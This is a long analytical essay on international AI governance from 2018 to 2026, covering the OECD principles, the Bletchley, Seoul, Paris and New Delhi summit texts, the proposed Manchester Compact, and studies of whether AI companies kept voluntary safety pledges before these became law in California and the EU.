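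Defenders can reply that the principles had to be broad because the OECD works by consensus. A draft that required licences for powerful models, or banned them, would probably have failed. The OECD's earlier texts were also broad and still had effects. In its 2019 announcement, reproduced in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD credits its privacy guidelines with underlying many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia, and describes its principles of corporate governance as an international benchmark. The OECD has an interest in this account, but Australia's Privacy Act supports it.

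The reply is a good explanation of why so many governments adopted the text, but a less convincing one of what they did afterwards, because the definition, which has gone furthest into law, is also among the most precise parts. Broad agreement seems to have been most useful in giving the OECD the standing to produce more specific work later, including the revised definition and the Hiroshima questions. Legislators may yet borrow more from the AI principles, which are only seven years old. The privacy guidelines were eight years old when Australia cited them in its statute.

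## 2023 to 2026: the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul commitments and later summit texts

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on the risks of frontier AI. They did so at the AI Safety Summit, which Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted at Bletchley Park. The Ditchley Foundation had held a preparatory meeting for the summit. The OECD principles apply to all AI, but the declaration concentrates on the most capable general-purpose models. Governments have since held further summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

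### What the Bletchley Declaration contains

The United States and China both agreed to the declaration, as did India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Kenya and most of the large European economies. New Zealand joined in October 2024, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). That text lists the countries as "represented" at the summit. The UK government (2023) called the result a "world-first agreement" between them.

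The governments extended the term "frontier AI" to narrower systems that could do comparable harm. They worried mainly that someone might misuse a model on purpose, or that a model might behave in ways its developers did not intend and could not control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and wrote that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not define "catastrophic" or mention extinction in the declaration.

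Both the Asilomar principles and the Bletchley Declaration covered catastrophic risks, but the governments of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, signed the declaration.

The Bletchley Declaration places few demands on companies, none of which signed it. Developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The governments also "encourage" everyone involved to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. A developer that ran no safety tests would clearly fall short, but one that ran a few weak tests could claim to have met its responsibility, because the declaration doesn't specify which tests count or who should see the results.

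In the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks and to develop their own policies in response, "recognising our approaches may differ". The declaration sets no deadline for either task, and the only future date it gives is 2024, for the governments' next meeting.

### Safety institutes and the scientific report

The Bletchley summit's most lasting results were organisations and reports. Around the time of the summit, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests models and researches their risks, with £100 million of initial funding. The United States, Japan and Singapore then set up similar institutes, according to India Education Diary's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. Quartz also reported a deal at Bletchley to vet companies' models before release. In May 2024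 the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes in a network, and in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) they affirmed the importance of working together on safety science.

The summit itself, as well as the declaration's wording, contributed to this. The British government told Parliament that it had launched its institute alongside the preparations for the summit. The summit gave ministers a date to work towards and an audience of other governments, some of which copied the idea of an institute.

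The governments also commissioned a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who had signed the Asilomar principles. This became the International AI Safety Report, modelled on the work of the United Nations' climate panel, which summarises research so that negotiators can argue about policy without first arguing about the facts. The first full edition, with more than a hundred contributors, came out a week before the Paris summit of February 2025. The second came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

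The UN now also has a scientific panel on AI, which Bengio chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa and which released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act, and Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The warning exposes a weakness in the Bletchley agenda, which put shared understanding first and let each country decide when it understood enough to act.

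### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at the second summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The American companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

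Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which sets out what the framework should contain.

The Seoul commitments centre on thresholds, which the OECD describes as points, fixed in advance, above which a developer needs to take further precautions. Under the commitments, a company has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. It should explain how it chose them, give specific examples of intolerable situations and take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate.

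Suppose a developer decides it would be intolerable for a model to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. It assesses how close the model is to that point before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. If the model reaches that point, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block the relevant answers and tighter security to prevent theft of the model's weights. It then assesses the remaining risk and can go ahead if that risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk below the threshold, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

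To support this promise, the companies also agreed to assign staff and resources to the work, be open about how they were carrying it out, and explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as academics and governments took part. They also affirmed current good practices, including letting outside experts attack their models to find weaknesses and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound.

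### Why the Seoul text is a commitment

The Seoul text names 16 companies and requires each to publish a safety framework by February 2025. A journalist could then check whether Samsung, for example, had published one. Many of the companies did, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve frameworks.

The promise not to develop or deploy an excessively risky model is harder to check, because the company itself sets the threshold, runs or commissions the tests and judges whether its safeguards are adequate. Two companies could release equally dangerous models and both keep the promise if one had set its threshold higher. The text requires that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which rules out the vaguest thresholds, but it doesn't assign that assessment to anyone outside the company.

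A company can also change its approach if it says so publicly and gives reasons. This flexibility is reasonable because the science was immature in 2024, and a threshold set then might soon prove unsuitable. But a company could use the same freedom to raise a threshold just before its next model reached it. The transparency promise also excludes details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. In practice, the company decides which details qualify.

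The companies that signed the Seoul commitments firmly promised to publish a document, but were much less firm about what happens afterwards. If a risky release goes ahead, critics and employees can still quote a specific sentence from that document.

Governments promised less at Seoul than the companies did. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, ten countries and the EU affirmed their dedication to cooperation and dialogue. The next day, ministers from a larger group of countries agreed to develop proposals on severe risks for discussion before the French summit. China did not sign the ministers' statement, although a Chinese company had joined the companies' commitments.

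### Paris, February 2025

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called the third meeting the AI Action Summit, and "action" largely meant investing in AI and getting people to use it. The Paris meeting had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, while Bletchley had been capped at 100 people from about 30, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion.

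The priorities in the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Digital Watch, 2025) include wider access to AI, avoiding market concentration, jobs and environmental sustainability. Nine countries launched a platform to support AI in the public interest, and the signatories backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. The statement leaves out frontier AI and catastrophic harm. On safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits but wrote only that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there", although the companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by this summit.

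Away from the leaders at Seoul, Britain's institute and the OECD brought together experts to discuss thresholds. The experts came from AI companies and from the nuclear and aviation industries, which both have long experience of deciding how much risk is acceptable. Bengio promoted his report at side events.

The United States and Britain declined to sign. The American government gave no reasons, according to the Law Gazette, but CSIS reports that the administration disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*).

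A British government spokesperson, by contrast, said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The government denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the decision, partly because it kept open the chance of working closely with the United States. Days later the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which was consistent with its stated concern about security.

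Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had also agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, are missing from Digital Watch's list of signatories. China, France and India signed. Counts of signatories vary, partly because the list mixes countries with organisations such as the AI company Hugging Face.

Safety advocates disliked the statement for different reasons from Vance's. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign it because it was vague and unambitious, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, complains that people working on AI safety had expected a change of priorities but thought the hosts would still respect the process begun at Bletchley. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits.

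### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit. Some participants hoped it would help middle powers keep the benefits of AI from going mainly to a few American and Chinese companies. Fortune (2026) judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

The United States and Britain both rejoined the signatories for the New Delhi declaration. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 countries and international organisations, including China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Cuba. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian information site Vikaspedia, gives a later total of 91.

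The United States and Iran were both able to endorse the declaration, which suggests that it demands little of either. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It covers access to computing, skills, scientific research, economic growth and energy efficiency, and in most of these areas the governments "take note" of a voluntary charter, platform or playbook. In the passage on secure and trusted AI, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies that allow innovation. The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier".

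The American change of mind is easy to understand, since the New Delhi text stresses national sovereignty and treats energy as a matter of efficiency. Britain's is harder to reconcile with its objection that the Paris statement was too weak on governance and national security, because the New Delhi statement it endorsed was weaker.

Between 2023 and 2026, the number of governments supporting a summit text roughly tripled, while severe risk went from taking up most of the text to not appearing at all. The focus changed partly because many of the newer participants lack computing power and trained people, which is a more immediate problem for them than a model that escapes its developer's control. A change of government in Washington and the hosts' interest in attracting investment also contributed. The later texts expanded on development and the digital divide, which the Bletchley Declaration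 had mentioned, but dropped the attention to severe risk that had made it unusual.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

Safety returned to the agenda in the autumn of 2026. In September Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI, and offered the country as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact and gave some details.

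Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees, about a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, and quoted from it. The institute wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. It believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

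The compact would rest on four "guardrails", which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
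- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and developers keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

The first and last are principles in the style of Asilomar. The guardrails on incidents and independent checks could become commitments if negotiators settled what counts as an incident, how many hours a developer has to report it, and who appoints the experts. Burnham suggested to the committee that the experts could be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). That would go well beyond the Seoul commitments, under which companies only had to explain whether outsiders were involved.

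The compact is so far only a proposal, with no text. The Prime Minister's Office has not said whether it would be binding, or whether companies would sign it as well as states. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States will hand over the presidency. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

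In the same answer to the committee, Burnham said that the King "has been convening work around this as well" and that a session at the palace would follow up the work at Ditchley. He treated the two efforts as related, though the compact is a matter for governments.

Liam Byrne, the MP questioning Burnham, asked whether the companies would accept such principles, and complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, had told him that governments needed to intervene. Both can be true, since a company may want rules that slow all its rivals equally and still prefer to decide what outsiders can publish about it.

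### The American position

The United States will be harder to persuade than the companies. By November 2025 it had rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control" of AI, the Deccan Herald reported. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact at that year's G20 summit, which President Donald Trump boycotted over an unrelated dispute with South Africa. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump rejected the idea of global AI rules when Burnham took his case to the UN in September 2026. On the same visit, however, Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States.

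The G20 already has a compact on AI, which leans towards the US position. The G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) shows that members agreed the text in North Carolina on 2 September 2026, under the US presidency, and that it presents AI as a source of productivity and growth. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that all members backed the US preference for using existing regulators over creating new ones for AI, but that large differences over oversight and safety remain. Burnham needs the same governments to accept outside checks on developers within about a year of signing the compact.

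He has some room to do it. The White House accord of September 2026 includes independent audits, so the Trump administration evidently accepts outside checks that companies agree to voluntarily. Burnham also borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump. A voluntary Manchester Compact with similar promises looks possible, but a binding one would require Washington to reverse its position. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists other obstacles, including China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

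Burnham's government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A long negotiation with Washington could therefore delay binding rules in Britain.

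## 2018 to 2026: whether voluntary AI pledges changed what companies did

A delay to binding rules would matter less if voluntary pledges worked well in the meantime. Researchers have good evidence on which promises AI companies kept, but much less on whether the companies would have behaved differently if they had made none.

### Codes and principles before the company pledges

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, ran an experiment on individual developers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, was updating its code of ethics for the first time since 1992. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company and choose what they would do in 11 situations. In one, they could take data home on a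 personal hard drive or stay late at work. The researchers told about half the participants, chosen at random, that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version of it. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards.

The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any of the 11 situations, among either students or professionals. The samples were small, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. In the situation about a duty to report a problem, 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the code picked the first option, compared with 33 of the 56 who did not. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The comparison group had also heard about ethical standards, so the experiment tested what the code added to a general reminder.

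Knowing about a scandal seemed to matter more. Nineteen students noticed that one situation resembled "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to limit their pollution only during official tests. None of the 19 said they would write such software, while students who did not mention the scandal were significantly more willing to do so. But the researchers could not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

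*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) gave reasons to expect little from principles. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published AI ethics statements, many of which resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient first, whereas a company's staff answer to its shareholders. Medicine also has centuries of professional norms, as well as ethics committees and professional boards that turn broad principles into rules for particular cases. Doctors can lose their licence for negligence, while AI developers are not licensed.

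This is an argument from analogy, and Mittelstadt did not measure what any company did. Mittelstadt also wrote that principles could count as a success if they led to regulation that gave developers clear duties to users and to the people whose data they use.

Researchers at Arizona State University collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of them from the last three years of that period. Only about 30% publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcement or implementation, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. The researchers counted internal committees and procedures as mechanisms, so the share with a mechanism that worked was probably lower. Governments created 36% of the programmes, so companies were not solely responsible for the missing mechanisms.

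Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, an essay based on the same database, gives an example of soft law that worked. Top academic journals publish stem cell research only if the scientists show that they followed agreed standards. Scientists need those journals for their careers, but an AI company can sell a model without anyone approving its ethics.

### The White House commitments

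In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), protect their models' weights from theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. They meant to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

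*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting threats from insiders. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

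The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did well where openness also helped them commercially. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising. On protecting model weights, the average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The low scores are partly due to secrecy, because describing defences in detail helps thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to meet two of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government.

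Companies scored highest on watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-made images and sound, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because half the companies did not make models that produce images or sound, and most of those received the points automatically. The eight that made such models averaged 84%.

These scores can be too low or too high. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a low score may only mean that a company did not disclose what it did. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for fairly small steps. Meta earned the child-protection point by partnering with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

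The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies chose to sign early rather than the effect of signing. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74% and the other companies 41%. The same problem affects this gap, because the members include some of the richest developers, which can afford large safety teams and people to write up their work.

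### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company had to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 that had published one and six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Ten of the 16 original signatories published a framework.

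*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight companies that failed to keep the promise, including all three Chinese signatories. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard and found fewer successes. In February 2025 it concluded that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI as well as Mistral, had not met every part of the promise.

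Three of the 12 frameworks would have existed without the Seoul summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted theirs, and the Seoul text drew on them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. METR's *Published company policies* dates Anthropic's first version to September 2023, eight months before the summit.

The other nine companies published their frameworks after the summit, several of them in February 2025, the month of the deadline. This is probably the best evidence that a voluntary AI pledge made companies do something new. But the European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models were due to begin that August, so some of the nine might have written a framework within months even without the pledge.

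Publishing a framework also falls well short of managing risk well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Nine companies scored zero for committing to look for previously unknown risks. None reached 25% for defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it would accept.

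Anthropic's 34% here is consistent with its 80% on the White House commitments, because Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had done the minimum, while Stelling and colleagues compared it with industries that have decades of practice. That is a demanding standard for a young field, but lack of knowledge can't explain all of the shortfall, because a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

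Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents and did not assess their conduct. G42 scored 38% for its governance of risk and Google DeepMind 12%, but this does not show that G42 is safer. A company whose models are far from the frontier may find it easy to promise strict rules that it does not expect to have to apply.

### The missing comparison group

None of these studies compares companies that made pledges with similar companies that made none. Signatories may therefore look better only because they promised what they already did. Ideally, researchers would score both groups before and after the pledge to see whether signatories improved more. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. They therefore recommend that companies report six months after making a commitment and make clear what they changed because of it.

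The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, seven of which signed at Seoul, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five of the seven signatories have published a framework, while the two non-signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, have not. The companies' home country would explain this difference about as well as signing would, because both non-signatories are Chinese and the only Chinese signatory in the index, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), has not published a framework either. Nine companies are too few to separate the two explanations.

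Seven outside experts graded the companies in the index on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades call for some caution because the institute campaigns on AI, and one indicator is whether a company's people endorsed the 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute published. The index's record of who signed and published what does not depend on the grades.

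McNamara and colleagues had a proper comparison group, but they tested whether reading a code of ethics changes people's private answers to hypothetical dilemmas. A public promise could work differently because other people can hold the company to it.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 British politicians tried to hold Google to its promises. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March without a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. Google published a six-page card about three weeks later and a longer report in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

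On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The page for PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 parliamentarians as signatories, although the press reported 60. TIME reported that they included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. The signatories asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to state which outside bodies test each model and when.

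Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5. According to the letter, Google had earlier refused to tell journalists whether any government agency had taken part in the testing. The signatories therefore got an answer to one of their questions, probably because they could quote a specific promise to disclose whether outsiders were involved.

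Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments is less certain than the letter suggests. Google had promised transparency, but the commitments set no deadline for it, and Google had labelled the model "experimental". The letter argues that a label makes no difference once anyone on the internet can use a model. This is the more sensible reading, since a dangerous model can do as much harm whatever it is called, but the commitments do not settle whether the label matters.

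The case is stronger under the White House commitments, in which Google promised to publish reports for all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art. Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet, and Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) concluded that the commitments almost certainly covered it.

Other companies also published little. Critics found Meta's model card for Llama 4 about as thin as Google's. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 would get no safety report because it was "not a frontier model", and OpenAI's reasoning models did beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI's position is consistent with the White House text, which covered only models that advanced the frontier but left each company to judge whether its own models did so.

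### How companies changed their promises

The Seoul commitments allow companies to revise their frameworks, and most of the best-documented revisions have weakened promises. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had removed this commitment by August. xAI had also replaced "would" with "may" throughout, so a promise to notify the police immediately in certain cases became a statement that it might notify them.

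Google DeepMind made similar changes between the second and third versions of its framework. In a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, the second version gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example of "substantial" acceleration, while the third refers only to "historical rates". The third version also replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and lets the company justify a release by arguing that it would add little to the risk competitors' models already pose.

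Some of these edits may have fixed bad drafting, and a company can become stricter in its internal practice while loosening its public wording. But neither company published a clear explanation, although the Seoul signatories had promised to explain changes publicly. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether an edit corrected the wording or weakened the commitment.

Anthropic did explain its changes when it published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had promised to pause by itself if it could not make a model safe enough, and it replaced this with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors were doing. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. One reviewer for its index wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across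 the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, who said the companies "are sprinting toward a cliff".

The companies have a serious argument for making their promises depend on what rivals do, since a careful developer that stops alone leaves the frontier to careless ones. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage in this way. But conditional promises make each company's standard depend on everyone else's. If one lowers its safeguards, a second can cite the first to justify lowering its own, and a third can cite both, so all of them can end up with weak safeguards without breaking a promise.

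It is also harder to shame a company into keeping a pledge that depends on what its rivals do, because the company can nearly always name a competitor that is doing less.

Companies have also strengthened some promises. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and the internal use of models. Meta described its methods for identifying risks in more detail, and Anthropic committed to outside audits. These changes mostly add to what a company will study or disclose, while the weakened promises were about stopping, which is a far greater burden.

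Promises about military work changed in a similar way. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gave up a Pentagon contract when the department demanded unrestricted use. This is unusually good evidence of a company keeping to a stated limit, because it cost Anthropic money. However, a company can hardly enforce limits on use it cannot observe, and when a journalist asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he did not know how the military had used the system. He said the use did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision.

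By mid-2026 company leaders sounded more willing to pause AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis expressed support for a pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. Each made this conditional on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on the same verifiable terms. No company had committed to pause first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

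Such an endorsement requires little of a company while its conditions are unmet. Outsiders also have less to check than they did with the earlier promises to pause, which each company could have kept or broken by itself.

### How pledges became law

The safety framework began as one company's policy in 2023, became a shared promise in Seoul in 2024, and is now a legal requirement in California and the European Union. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

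The statute also requires things that some companies had not promised. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include deaths or injuries resulting from the theft of a model's weights or from a loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act sets a general limit of 72 hours. The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body.

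The EU's AI Act created the legal duties, and a code of practice gives developers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety chapter must give the AI Office a framework and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, but it must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way. Mistral signed even though it never published the framework it had promised at Seoul.

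Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). For a company with sales of €20 billion a year, the maximum fine would be €600 million, which is much harder to treat as a routine business expense than a fine of $1 million in California.

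These approaching laws seem to have affected what companies published. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines neared. Models were also becoming more dangerous, which gave companies another reason to write more. Some of the new frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

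### Whether pledges hasten or delay legislation

Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' Seoul commitments but said that formal regulation would have to back them up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. On this view, pledges make regulation easier to introduce because companies try out a practice, legislators see that it is feasible, and a company that already publishes a framework has little reason to fight a bill requiring one. Mittelstadt argued the opposite, that companies' declarations give policy-makers a reason not to regulate.

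The history of the safety framework supports the first view, at least for the content of the laws. California's legislators required a kind of document that a dozen companies had already written. The Seoul pledge itself may not have been necessary, because legislators could have copied the idea from Anthropic's 2023 policy. European negotiators had settled the text of the AI Act before the companies met at Seoul, so the pledge could have influenced the later code but not the decision to legislate.

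Federal policy in the United States fits Mittelstadt's view better. The companies that signed in 2023 expected to keep their commitments until regulation replaced them. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a law to replace them, and the White House has collected another set of voluntary promises. Still, Congress might not have acted even without the companies' promises. The government later rescinded Biden's binding executive order on AI, as Wang and colleagues point out, but nobody withdrew the companies' 2023 commitments.

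California's legislature and Congress faced largely the same companies and the same pledges, but only California legislated. Pledges therefore don't reliably prevent legislation or bring it about, and the politics of each legislature probably matter more.

Pledges have had a clearer influence on the kind of law that legislators pass. California's statute mostly holds a company to its own written framework and lets it choose its own thresholds. This gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will", because a framework without definite commitments is harder to violate. xAI made its framework vaguer the month before the governor signed the bill, though there is no evidence that the bill was the reason. The European code reduces this incentive by specifying what a framework must contain.

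## September to December 2026: how the text was drafted and what it says

King Charles III invited several AI companies to discuss a new set of voluntary principles, and they met on 17 September 2026 at Dumfries House, a country house in Ayrshire, outside Glasgow. The companies already had legal duties in California and Europe to publish safety frameworks. The Ditchley Foundation says the aim was to consider whether those present could "collectively" champion a set of principles, which suggests they had no agreed text beforehand.

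### The meeting at Dumfries House

According to Faisal, the guests included Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar and Britain's AI minister Kanishka Narayan. People from Anthropic also came. The meeting was private, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from the King's remarks.

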